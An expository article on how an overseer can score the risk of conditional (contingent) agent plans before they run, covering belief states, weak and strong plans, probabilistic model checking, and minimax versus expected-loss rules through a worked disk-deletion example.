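# Scoring the Risk of Conditional Agent Plans Before They Run

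## What is a conditional plan, and what does an overseer know before it runs?

A conditional plan is one whose later actions depend on what the agent observes while carrying out the earlier ones. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out courses of action in advance, also call it a contingent or contingency plan. Everyday instructions often take this form. Pryor and Collins's *Planning for Contingencies* gives the example of a driver who should try Western Avenue but take Ashland if traffic has blocked it.

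Robots, planetary rovers and software agents all run conditional plans. In some settings an overseer, who may be a person or another system, must approve the plan before the agent starts. The overseer can read every branch of the plan, where a branch is the part that runs after one particular sequence of observations. Only one branch will run, and nobody knows which at the time of approval. The overseer must give a single answer about the whole plan, even though one branch may be harmless and another may destroy something valuable.

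One small example is used throughout. An agent must free disk space, and the obvious way is to delete some old data. A backup of the data exists with probability 0.9. Under plan A, the agent deletes the data without checking for a backup. Under plan B, it first runs a check, then deletes the data if the check reports a backup and leaves it alone otherwise. Under plan C, it leaves the data alone from the start. The check reports a backup with probability 0.98 when one exists and 0.05 when none does. The loss is 100 for deleting data that has no backup, 1 for leaving the data in place (the disk stays full), and 0 for anything else.

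### States, actions and observations

The usual model of such a problem begins with states. A state specifies everything about the world that matters to the task. In the disk example, that is whether a backup exists and whether the data are still there. Actions move the world from one state to another, sometimes unreliably. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot in an office building that sometimes stays put when it tries to move, sometimes turns too far, and cannot always tell a corridor from a corner. The paper's model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has one table of probabilities for the state an action leads to and another for the observation the agent then receives. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

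Blumenthal and Shani (2023), in *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning*, separate actuation actions, which change the world, from sensing actions, which return the values of certain facts without changing the world. In the disk example, deletion is an actuation action and the check is a sensing action. Blumenthal and Shani make this separation only for ease of exposition, and Kaelbling and colleagues don't make it, since one action can both change the world and provide information. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and one that drives on may learn that it was in a dead end by crashing. An overseer has reason to follow Kaelbling and colleagues here, because a step labeled "check" can itself do damage. Pryor and Collins give the example of a package that may contain a bomb, which would explode if the package were dropped. Dropping the package would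 reveal whether it contains a bomb, but no sound plan for making the bomb safe could include that action.

A plan can branch only on observations. In *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, Poole (2013) writes that a robot "cannot condition its action on what is true in the world", only on what it senses and remembers. Poole's robot wants to enter a lab but is unsure whether the door is locked or where the key is, and its sensor sometimes reports the key when it is absent and sometimes misses it when it is there. The robot cannot follow the instruction "if the key is here, pick it up", but it can follow "if the sensor reports the key, pick it up". Plan B's condition must also depend on an observation, so the agent deletes if the check reports a backup, even if none exists. That error can lead to a loss of 100.

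A robot always knows what its sensor reported, but it may be unsure what the reading means. Blumenthal and Shani illustrate this with a detector that is unreliable about whether there is a wall in front of the robot. They replace the detector in the model with a green light that the robot sees perfectly but that comes on unreliably when there is a wall. The problem is the same in both models.

### Belief states

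Since part of the state is hidden, planners keep track of a belief state, which is what the agent knows of the hidden state at a given point in the plan. In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) a belief state is a set, containing every state that is still possible. Where sensors are exact, each observation strikes out the states that would have produced a different one. Kaelbling and colleagues use a probability distribution over states instead, and update it by Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the current probability of state s, and the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new probability of state s′ is

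b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

Here T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in s′, and the last term makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues apply the rule to a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot starts out equally likely to be on any of the other three, which look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way. After the robot tries to go east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares are 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it tries east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it is at the far right, even though every square it has seen looks the same.

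The same arithmetic applies to the disk. Before the check, the probability of a backup is 0.9. A report of a backup raises it to 0.882 ÷ 0.887, or about 0.994, and the absence of a report lowers it to 0.018 ÷ 0.113, or about 0.16. A set-valued belief state would stay the same in either case, because the check can make both kinds of error and so "backup" and "no backup" both remain possible whatever it reports.

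If a belief state is a properly computed distribution, the agent also doesn't need the full record of past actions and observations, because the record adds no information about the present state. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) still builds on this construction. Its agent plans on the belief induced by its history of actions and observations.

### Trees, programs and loops

*Hybrid Conditional Planning using Answer Set Programming* (Yalciner, Nouman and colleagues, 2017), which plans for a service robot that sets a kitchen table, defines a conditional plan as a tree of actions. An actuation action has at most one outgoing edge, while a sensing action has at least two, one for each possible outcome. Plan B is a small tree of this type, with the check at the root, one edge leading to deletion and the other to no further action.

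A conditional plan can also be written as a small program. *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (Levesque, 1996) treats plans as programs in a simple robot language. The planner's task is to find a program that the robot would know at the outset to reach the goal. Plan B is a one-line program: run the check, and if it reports a backup, delete, else stop. Programs can be much shorter than trees because branches can share common steps. Pryor and Collins describe the repetition that occurs without this sharing in their own planner, Cassandra. Its plan to open a combination safe and spend the money on an evening out had one branch for every possible combination, and each branch repeated the steps for the restaurant and the movies.

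A plan's tree is different from its execution tree, which contains every course the plan can take, with a branch for each possible observation or outcome. Plan B has two branches but four possible executions, because a backup may or may not exist whatever the check's result. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* describes a plan's possible state sequences as this second kind of tree, and notes that one can also look at the probability distribution over states at each step. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* points out that if actions and observations are deterministic, each starting state yields a single path through the tree.

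A plan with no branches is a fixed sequence of actions, like plan A or the empty plan C. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) shows what branching can gain, using the example of an agent that builds a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 0.5 if there is a moat and 0.25 if there is none. Two digs followed by one attempt at the castle succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375. If the agent instead checks for a moat after each dig, stops digging once it has one, and digs at most three times, the probability of success rises to 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.46875, while the average number of digs falls from 2 to 1.75.

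If the agent may also go back and try again after a failure, it will eventually finish the castle with probability 1. This plan has a loop, and on these figures it looks like the best one, but nobody can set a limit beforehand on how many actions it will take. *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A* has a similar loop, in which an agent repeatedly drops some ice, picks it up and checks it until the check comes out right. Longer and longer plans without loops can approximate such a loop, but if the loop never ends, none of them is equivalent to it. An overseer can therefore go through every execution of a finite tree but may be unable to do so for a loop.

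### Early planners and POMDPs

Classical planning programs produced fixed sequences of actions, without branches. Pryor and Collins explain that these programs relied on three assumptions: the planner knows the starting conditions fully, every action has a predictable outcome, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. A plan needs no branches if all three hold. Warren's Warplan-C, from 1976, was an early exception. It could handle actions with two possible outcomes, but it never rejoined branches once they had split. Researchers then largely dropped the subject until the early 1990s, when they built several planners that used branches, including SENSp and CNLP in 1992 and Cassandra shortly afterwards. Cassandra's contribution was to make the choice of branch an explicit step in the plan, so the planner also had to ensure that the agent would have the information it needed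 to choose.

*Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces POMDPs to work by Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971. Kaelbling and colleagues set out to bring these results from operations research into artificial intelligence. The "policy tree" they describe is a conditional plan. Its top node gives the first action, and an edge for each possible observation leads to the next action.

Cassandra did not use probabilities and was designed to produce plans that succeed in every known contingency. In a POMDP, the aim is usually to maximise average reward, so a rare disaster counts in proportion to its probability. An overseer can use either criterion to score a plan.

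### Losses in the running example

A loss is a number that measures how bad one complete execution is. A plan's worst-case score is the largest loss among the executions that the overseer counts as possible. Its expected-risk score is the average loss over executions, weighted by probability.

Because the number applies to the complete execution rather than to single steps, it has to account for whatever happens along the way. Poole handles this by including the resources used in the final state. His robot starts with 200 units of resources and uses some on every action. Its final score is the number of units left, plus 1000 if it gets into the lab without crashing or minus 1000 if it crashes, with no adjustment otherwise. The disk example is simpler, and the check itself carries no penalty.

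Plan B has four possible executions.

| Does a backup exist? | Does the check report one? | What the agent does | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deletes the data | 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Leaves the data | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Deletes the data | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 100 |
| No | No | Leaves the data | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 1 |

Adding up the rows with equal losses gives plan B a loss of 100 with probability 0.005, a loss of 1 with probability 0.113, and no loss with probability 0.882. Plan A has a loss of 100 with probability 0.1 and no loss with probability 0.9. Plan C always has a loss of 1. The check therefore cuts the chance of losing the data for good from one in ten to one in two hundred, but it also leaves the disk full in about 11% of cases, including a few (probability 0.018) in which deletion would have been safe. Whether B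 is better than C depends on the scoring rule, because C has the smaller worst-case loss and B has the smaller average loss.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Before plan B runs, the overseer does not know which branch it will take. Under the model, the check will report a backup with probability 0.887 and fail to report one with probability 0.113. The agent will learn which branch to take as soon as it has run the check.

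An overseer who knew which branch would run still wouldn't know whether a backup exists. In the branch where the agent deletes the data, there is no backup in about one case in 177, and the agent gets no further observation that would warn it. In the other branch the agent is much less sure whether a backup exists, but the loss is 1 either way. The quality of the check determines how much of the uncertainty is about which branch will run and how much is about what happens inside it. Plan A has only one branch, so the whole 10% chance that there is no backup falls inside that branch. A perfect check would turn all of that into uncertainty about which branch will run, and the branch with the deletion would then be safe. A better check lets the agent find out whether a backup exists before it acts, without changing the chance that one exists.

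The model may also be wrong, which the table doesn't cover. Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and their belief states give the true probabilities only if that assumption holds. Cassandra needed no probabilities, but its guarantee held only if someone had listed every source of uncertainty and every outcome of each, and if nothing changed except through the actions in the plan. In the disk example, the figure of 0.05 for false reports could be too low. The check may also find a backup that turns out to be unreadable, or another user may remove the backup between the check and the deletion. An overseer can correct a wrong probability within the existing tree, but a missing outcome is harder to deal with because the tree looks complete without it.

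### Actions that cannot be undone

None of this would matter much if mistakes were easy to undo. Pryor and Collins grant that a planner may get away with ignoring uncertainty when there is little of it or when failures are easy to recover from. Their counterexample is someone who trusts a forecast of sun, leaves the umbrella at home, and cannot use it once the rain has started. The three disk plans differ in whether they can be reversed. Data the agent leaves in place can still be deleted later, but a later review cannot restore data deleted without a backup, so approval has to come before the deletion.

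An agent can plan only as far as its next observation, act, and then plan the rest. Pryor and Collins note that this saves it from preparing for contingencies that never arise. They also warn that early steps, including sensing steps, can change the world, so an agent that takes them before it has a complete plan may make its goal impossible to reach.

The need to review a plan before it runs can limit how complex the plan may be. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith (2012), working at NASA, studied daily plans for a Mars rover whose energy use, timing and position are all uncertain. NASA ruled out loops in these plans because the rover's resources only run down, so it is never in the same state twice, and its next action has to depend on what is left. Even without loops, the ideal plan could have a great many branches. But scientists and operations staff have to be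 able to understand and modify the plan, and they have limited time to put it through detailed simulations of light, energy, heat, movement and terrain. Storage on the rover and bandwidth to it are also limited. Meuleau and Smith therefore looked for the best plan with at most k branch points, where k = 0 gives a fixed sequence. Within the model, such a plan can never be better than the best unrestricted one, but staff can examine it.

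At the other extreme, there may be no plan to examine. Complete contingent plans can be prohibitively large in practical problems, according to *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, and many planners avoid writing them out. Blumenthal and Shani's planner, for example, works out each action only after the agent has carried out the previous one. An overseer of such an agent can approve a goal, a model and a method of choosing actions, but has no finished tree to score.

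## How can a branching plan be checked without running it?

An overseer can check a conditional plan by tracing it from the initial belief state. The overseer works out how each action would change that state and, at each observation, splits it into one belief state for each possible result. At every step, the overseer checks whether the rules permit the next action and whether a forbidden state has become possible. The trace covers every branch, including those that would almost never run.

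### Tracing with sets of states

The simplest trace represents each belief state as a set of possible states. After an action, the set contains every state the action could produce from any state in the old set. Each observation then removes the states in which it could not occur.

Bertoli, Cimatti and Roveri (2001), in *Conditional Planning under Partial Observability as Heuristic-Symbolic Search in Belief Space*, define plan execution so that an action is applicable only if the agent could take it in every state of the current set. Otherwise, the result is the empty set, which stands for failure. A failure in any branch that could run makes the whole plan fail.

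Bertoli and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room of four squares. It starts in one of the two western squares, which have a wall between them, and must end in the southwest one. Its sensors detect walls, but the two western squares look the same to it. The plan first sends the robot east, into the northeast or southeast square. If it then senses a wall to the north, it goes south and then west. Otherwise, it goes west. In both branches the final set of possible positions contains only the southwest square, so the plan works from either start. Bertoli and colleagues merge the two branches' final sets, which is enough to show that a plan reaches its goal, but an overseer who wants to know which branch is dangerous has to keep the sets separate.

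The set of possible states can shrink even if the agent observes nothing. The textbook chapter *Conditional planning* traces three compare-and-swap steps that sort any three binary digits. The eight possible inputs are reduced to six arrangements after the first step, five after the second, and four after the third, and those four are all sorted.

For plan B, the initial set contains "backup" and "no backup", and the check never rules out either. If the check reports a backup, the agent deletes the data, possibly with no backup in place. Plan B therefore fails if the overseer has forbidden that state. Plan A fails for the same reason, and plan C passes. The trace doesn't measure probability, so a plan with a one in ten chance of reaching the forbidden state fails just as a plan with a one in two hundred chance does.

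Plan B fails because the check can report a backup that doesn't exist. If the check's only error were to miss real backups, a reported backup would leave "backup" as the only possible state, and deletion would be safe. The agent leaves the data alone when the check misses a backup, so plan B would pass.

### Tracing with probabilities

To tell plan A from plan B, the overseer has to trace probabilities, applying Bayes' rule at each observation. If the check reports a backup, the chance that none exists falls from 10% to 0.005 ÷ 0.887, or about 0.56%.

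For longer plans it is easier to work backwards from the end. Let h(n, s) be the probability that the plan will reach a forbidden state, given that it has got to point n and the true state is s. This is 1 if s is forbidden, and 0 if the plan has ended in a permitted state. At any other point, where the plan takes action a,

h(n, s) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × Σₒ O(o | s′, a) × h(next(n, o), s′)

Here next(n, o) is the point where the plan continues after observation o. The probability of harm for the whole plan is the average of h at the starting point, weighted by the initial belief state:

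P(harm) = Σₛ b(s) × h(start, s)

Kaelbling and colleagues use a recursion of the same form to find the expected reward of a fixed policy. For plan B, h(start, s) is 0 if there is a backup and 0.05 if there is none, so the probability of harm before the check is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Once the check has reported a backup, the probability is 0.56%.

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, points out that if a plan must succeed with probability 1, checking it requires only sets of possible states, not their exact probabilities. For any lower threshold, the exact probabilities matter. This also affects how much computation checking takes, because a finite problem has finitely many sets of states but infinitely many probability distributions over them.

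### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Planning researchers classify plans by which of their executions succeed. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) gives the standard treatment of the three usual classes. A weak solution reaches the goal on at least one execution path, a strong solution on every path, and a strong cyclic solution on every fair path (Nau, *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*). A path is fair if any action repeated forever in the same state keeps producing each of its possible outcomes. The standard example of a strong cyclic plan is to keep trying to pick up a block until it works (Traverso, 1999, *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*).

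*Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning* (Baral, Eiter and Zhao, 2005) gives an example with four states. Action x leads from b to c, and from c it leads either to the goal e or back to b. Action y leads from b or c to a dead end. A plan that always takes x is strong cyclic because, although it may go back and forth between b and c many times, it can still reach e from either of them and never stops anywhere else. No strong plan exists, because a strong plan may not contain a loop.

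An overseer can restate each definition as a condition on harm. A plan meets the weak condition if at least one execution avoids every forbidden state, and the strong condition if all executions do. It meets the strong cyclic condition if it can still finish without harm from every point it can reach, and stops only when it has done so. If outcomes are fair, such a plan will eventually finish without harm. Forbidden states must count as dead ends. Otherwise, a plan that broke something at each failed attempt would pass as long as it succeeded in the end.

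The disk plans show how much a plan's success can differ from its safety. The table adds a variant of plan B in which the agent repeats the backup check until the result is positive, then deletes the data.

| Plan | Frees the disk | Avoids deleting data with no backup | Probability of losing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | Weak | 0.1 |
| B | Weak | Weak | 0.005 |
| B, with repeated checks | Strong cyclic | Weak | 0.1 |
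| C | Never | Strong | 0 |

Repeating the check until it reports a backup brings back the whole risk of plan A. Suppose that no backup exists and that the check's errors are independent. Each check wrongly reports a backup with probability 0.05, and otherwise the agent returns to where it started. The probability of harm from that state is therefore h = 0.05 + 0.95h, so h = 1. Fairness guarantees that the loop will end, and here it can end only in a false report. The last report alone would also mislead the overseer. If one check finds no backup and the next reports one, the chance that none exists is about 21%, not the 0.56% that the last report alone would suggest.

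Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, define safety as never entering a fail state. To check a given policy, they assign 1 to every fail state and give every other state the highest value among the states that could follow it. The policy is safe if the starting state has the value 0. They also show how to turn this into a strong cyclic problem. They add an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action taken outside a fail state, and they make fail states inescapable. Under fairness, a policy in the altered problem always reaches the artificial goal exactly when it avoids every fail state.

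Harm can become unavoidable before it happens. Schmalz and Jain call a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee to avoid failure from it, and they call a policy's choice a fault if it could take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. An overseer who traces only a fixed number of steps could therefore approve a plan that reaches an unsafe state but has not yet failed. *Conditional planning* gives the example of an animal that must cross a desert between a river and a pasture. Its hunger and thirst rise every period, and it dies if either reaches level 3. The chapter's algorithm starts with all the states in which the animal is alive, removes those in which it cannot be sure to survive another period, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the remaining states, the animal can survive only by going back and forth between the river and the pasture. A short trace might end with the animal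 alive at the pasture but too thirsty to get back to the river.

When no strong plan exists, Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, look for a best-effort plan. They use "environment" to mean a rule that settles how every uncertain outcome turns out. A plan is best-effort if no other plan succeeds in all the environments where it succeeds and in at least one more. Such a plan always exists, and if there are any strong plans, they are the only best-effort ones. If the aim is just to keep the data safe, plan B is not best-effort, because plan C always keeps the data safe. But where no strong plan exists, a best-effort plan may still be very dangerous, and the overseer has to find out how dangerous by other means.

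### What the agent will know

Aminof and colleagues assume that the agent can see the state, as do Schmalz and Jain. If the agent can't, a check that traces only the true state may pass a plan that no agent could carry out, such as one that deletes the data only if a backup really exists. *Conditional planning* points out that a plan must use the same action in two states that the agent cannot tell apart.

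The robot in the four-square room shows how this can lead to unnecessary moves. If it starts in the southwest square, it is already at its goal, but it still has to leave and come back because it can't rule out being in the northwest square. Someone who could see the true state would tell it to stay where it is.

An agent can use memory to tell apart states that look alike, as the robot in the corridor did, so the trace has to include whatever the agent remembers. Rintanen does this with an execution graph, in which each node pairs a state of the world with a point in the plan. After the check in plan B, there are two possible states and two points in the plan, which makes four pairs. The point in the plan determines what the agent does next, and the state determines whether that action does harm. The graph is finite if there are finitely many states and plan points, even when the plan has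 loops.

The overseer may know more than the agent. If it knows that no backup exists, it should give that state a probability of 1, which raises plan B's risk of harm from 0.5% to 5%. The overseer still cannot assume that the agent will leave the data alone, because the agent will act on the report.

### Knowledge-based programs

Some plans branch on what the agent knows. Lang and Zanuttini (2012), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, study programs with instructions of the form "if the agent knows φ, do this, otherwise do that". Such a program can be exponentially shorter than an equivalent plan that branches on observations. But the agent has to work out what it knows while the program runs, and an overseer has to work out in advance what the agent could know at each branch.

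Their example has two facts, each true or false. They could be two valves that may be open or closed. At first the agent knows nothing about either. It tests whether the valves are in the same position, and if they are not, it switches valve 1. It then tests whether both are open. The program has four traces, one for each starting state:

| Valve 1 | Valve 2 | Result of the first test | Switches valve 1? | Result of the second test | What the agent knows at the end |
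|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Same | No | Both open | Both are open |
| Closed | Closed | Same | No | Not both open | Both are closed |
| Open | Closed | Different | Yes | Not both open | Both are closed |
| Closed | Open | Different | Yes | Both open | Both are open |

Four states are possible at the start, and the first test leaves two of them. If the valves differ, switching valve 1 makes them match. Because the valves now match, the agent can conclude from the answer "not both open" that both are closed. Without the first test, the same answer would leave three possibilities.

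Lang and Zanuttini call a program a valid plan if it always terminates and every trace ends with the agent sure that the goal holds. It isn't enough for the goal to be true if the agent doesn't know it. Here the goal is to know each valve's position, and all four traces achieve it.

The logic also distinguishes not knowing that a backup exists from the stronger condition of knowing that none exists, which is easy to confuse with it. An agent that doesn't know whether there is a backup will delete the data if told to do so unless it knows that there is no backup, but will keep the data if told to delete it only when it knows that there is one.

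In these programs, tests always give correct answers. The disk check is sometimes wrong, so it can never make the agent certain that a backup exists, and an agent that needed certainty would never delete anything. Lang and Zanuttini point to earlier work by Laverny and Lang on programs that branch on beliefs and allow for noisy observations. Such a program might tell the agent to delete the data if the probability of a backup is at least 0.99. When Plan B's check reports a backup, that probability is 0.994, which meets the threshold but would not meet one of 0.999.

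### Probabilistic model checking

A probabilistic model checker can do these traces automatically. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using Storm, an open-source checker. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the state is visible. A policy picks an action in every state. With the actions fixed, only chance determines the next state, so the plan and its environment together form a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another.

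Volk and colleagues demonstrate this on a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit from the trees before a raven arrives. The players choose which fruit to pick only when the die shows a basket. A small version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500. The user must keep the number of states finite, because a counter without an upper limit could keep the program building the model forever.

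The user also specifies a property to check, such as "the plan eventually reaches a forbidden state". The checker solves a system of equations like the recursion for h and returns either the probability or whether it meets a given limit. In the chain for plan B, the probability of eventually losing the data is 0.005, so the plan would pass a limit of 1% and fail a limit of 0.1%. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that a checker can also work on the environment without a plan, finding the highest and lowest probability of an event over all policies. For losing the data, these are 0.1 and 0, so an overseer who knew nothing about the agent's plan could only place the risk between those two values.

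A learned policy can be checked this way without being written out in full. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* describes how a tool called COOL-MC builds the chain step by step from the initial state. The tool queries the policy for an action in each reachable state and adds only the states that could follow that action. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool to policies for managing blood platelet stocks, also accounts for limits on what an agent can see. The policy receives only the observation for each state, so it chooses the same action in any two states with the same observation, while the environment's next state depends on the true state.

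*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the policy and checks the resulting chain with Storm. A "memoryless" policy chooses each action based only on the current state, so one answer per state is enough. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) explains that when a policy has memory, each possible history becomes a separate state of the chain. An agent whose next action depends on its whole transcript would need this larger kind of chain.

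These methods check a plan against a model, and the model may leave something out. In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (2010), Cesta, Finzi and colleagues distinguish verification, which tests whether a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which tests whether the model captures what the experts know and want. They added tools for both to a program that drafts three-month plans for Mars Express, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars. The mission required maintenance windows to be two to five orbits apart. The planner's general model did not contain this rule, which a specialised procedure enforced. A checker that used only the general model could therefore have approved a plan that broke the rule.

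## Should the overseer look at the worst case or at the average?

Plan C has the lower worst-case score, 1 against 100 for plan B, so an overseer who goes by the worst case would approve C, which leaves the data alone. Plan B has the lower expected-risk score, 0.613 against 1, so an overseer who goes by the average would approve B, which lets the agent delete the data if the check reports a backup.

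### Wald's minimax rule

The statistician Abraham Wald gave the worst-case rule its standard mathematical form in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). His experimenter decides which observations to make, when to stop and what to conclude, basing each choice on the results so far. Such a procedure is a conditional plan, and its hidden state is the true probability distribution behind the data. Wald's minimax rule is to choose the procedure with the smallest maximum risk over all the distributions that could be the true one. Writers who count gains instead of losses call the rule maximin, since it maximizes the smallest gain.

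If the experimenter knew how probable each distribution was, Wald considered the procedure with the lowest average risk the best. But he thought that in many problems these probabilities don't exist, and that when they do, the experimenter usually doesn't know them. In those cases, he wrote, a minimax solution "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution". He compared the problem to a game in which Nature picks the distribution and the experimenter picks the procedure. He admitted that Nature can hardly want to cause harm, but since the experimenter doesn't know what Nature has picked, he found it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. His defence was cautious, and Savage (1972) recalled in *The Foundations of Statistics* that Wald put the rule forward without any motivation and said only that it might appeal to some.

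Strong plans in automated planning follow the same idea, since they have to work on every path, however unlikely. Rintanen points out in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* that an overseer can check a worst-case limit one execution at a time, because the plan meets the limit if every execution does. To compute an average, the overseer needs all the executions at once, with the probability of each. A worst-case rejection is also easy to explain to whoever wrote the plan, since the overseer only has to show one bad execution.

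### Four ways to score the same plan

For a conditional plan, "the worst case" is ambiguous because both the agent's observations and the hidden states within each branch are uncertain. The overseer can take the maximum or the average risk over each, which gives four rules.

| Over observations | Over hidden states within a branch | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 10 | 0.613 | 1 |
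| Maximum | Average | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | Maximum | 100 | 88.8 | 1 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In the branch of Plan B where the agent deletes the data, the average loss is 0.5 ÷ 0.887, or about 0.564, and the largest possible loss is 100. In the other branch, the loss is always 1. The second rule takes the larger of the two averages, 0.564 and 1, so it gives Plan B a score of 1. The third rule weights each branch's largest loss by the branch's probability, which gives 0.887 × 100 + 0.113 × 1, or about 88.8.

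Under the full worst case, in the last row, plans A and B have the same score. If the overseer had to free the disk and had only these two plans, they would have no reason under this rule to check for a backup first, although the check makes losing the data much less likely. The full average separates A from B, but it also puts B ahead of C. Plan B's loss is lower than C's by 1 in 88.2% of cases and higher by 99 in 0.5% of them. An overseer who uses the average therefore accepts a 1-in-200 chance of disaster to avoid the small loss from a full disk.

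The two mixed rules also respond oddly to changes in the check's accuracy. Under the second rule, B's worst branch is the one in which the agent does nothing, so B's score would stay at 1 if the check became perfect, or if it became worse but the rate of false reports did not exceed about 8.9%. The third rule can penalise an improvement. If the check never missed a real backup, the agent would delete the data more often, and B's score would rise from 88.8 to 90.6.

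Wald's own rule, which is not in the table, averages the loss over the observations for each hidden state, then takes the maximum over states. Plan B's average loss is 0.02 if there is a backup and 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95 if there is none, so B scores 5.95, against 100 for A and 1 for C. Wald's rule holds one hidden state fixed for the whole plan, while the third rule picks the worst state separately in each branch. An overseer who asks for "the worst case" without specifying the calculation could therefore receive 1, 5.95, 88.8 or 100 for the same plan.

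### Does the worst-case rule forbid nearly everything?

The best-known attack on maximin is the economist John Harsanyi's review of *A Theory of Justice*, the book in which the philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would use the rule to choose its institutions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) asks the reader to imagine living in New York and choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying out the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore rules out Chicago, however safe the flight and however good the job. The same reasoning would rule out crossing a street, driving over a bridge or getting married.

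Looking only at the worst case can rule out acting at all. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) write in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk* that an autonomous car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Savage gives the example of a paper-napkin manufacturer who doesn't know how the public will react to different levels of quality. Strictly following the minimax rule would make the manufacturer leave the business.

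An overseer could solve the problem with the Chicago job by scoring only the executions held to be possible and leaving a plane crash off the list, but this would bring back probabilities through a cut-off that nobody has stated or defended. A crash is possible, and the only reason to leave it out is that it is so improbable.

Harsanyi argues that the rule violates a requirement of continuity because it lets a very unlikely event control a decision, however small its probability. In the disk example, plan B's full worst-case score stays at 100 as the check's rate of false reports falls towards zero, and drops to 1 only when the rate is exactly zero. No amount of testing could distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in a trillion, but the score depends entirely on that difference.

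Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid probabilities by using maximin. Suppose a person can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays the same if the candidate doesn't. Whoever takes the first bet acts as if the candidate's chance were at least one half, whether or not they have thought about it. In the same way, he says, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one.

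This is too strong for the disk example. Given the check's error rates, C has a lower average loss than B whenever the probability that no backup exists is above about 17%, so an overseer could choose C without being close to certain that there is no backup. Harsanyi's point still holds for the rule in general, because the rule ignores the loss that comes with choosing the safer plan. If a full disk carried a loss of 99 instead of 1, the full worst case would still favour C, but an overseer using the average would choose C only if the probability of no backup were above 99.9%.

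### When tests stop mattering

Savage found that the worst-case rule can make free evidence useless, a fault that matters more for conditional plans. Suppose a person about to use a ladder realises that it may be defective. Replacing it brings a loss of 1 unit. Using it brings a loss of 10 if it is defective, because of the injury, and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Under the worst-case rule, the person replaces the ladder. Unless a free test is perfect, the person will do so whatever the test shows, because any plan that uses the ladder after a good result has an average loss above 1 if the ladder is defective.

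Plan B is in the same position. If there is no backup, its average loss is 1 + 99f, where f is the rate of false reports, so even a perfect check would only bring B level with C, whose loss is 1. Wald's averaging over observations gives B credit for the check when the overseer compares it with A, but it can't make B better than C.

Savage's remedy was to subtract, for each hidden state, the loss that even the best action for that state would bring. The remainder, which many writers call regret, is the loss that a better choice could have avoided. If no backup exists, a loss of 1 is unavoidable, so plan A's regret is 99 and plan B's is 4.95. Plan C's greatest regret is 1, which arises when there is a backup and the agent could have freed the disk. C still has the lowest score of the three, but a better check can now change the result. If false reports fell below about 1%, B's greatest regret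 would be smaller than C's.

One drawback of regret is that it depends on which plans are on offer, so adding a plan that nobody wants can change which of the others ranks first. Savage, who credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff, compares the effect to a customer switching from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. Someone who wanted a particular plan approved could exploit this by submitting a decoy alongside it.

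### The case for the average

According to Harsanyi, maximin and related rules prevailed among decision theorists from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, but theorists abandoned them as the rules' paradoxes became clear. Theorists came to hold instead that a rational person maximises expected utility or, in terms of losses, minimises expected loss.

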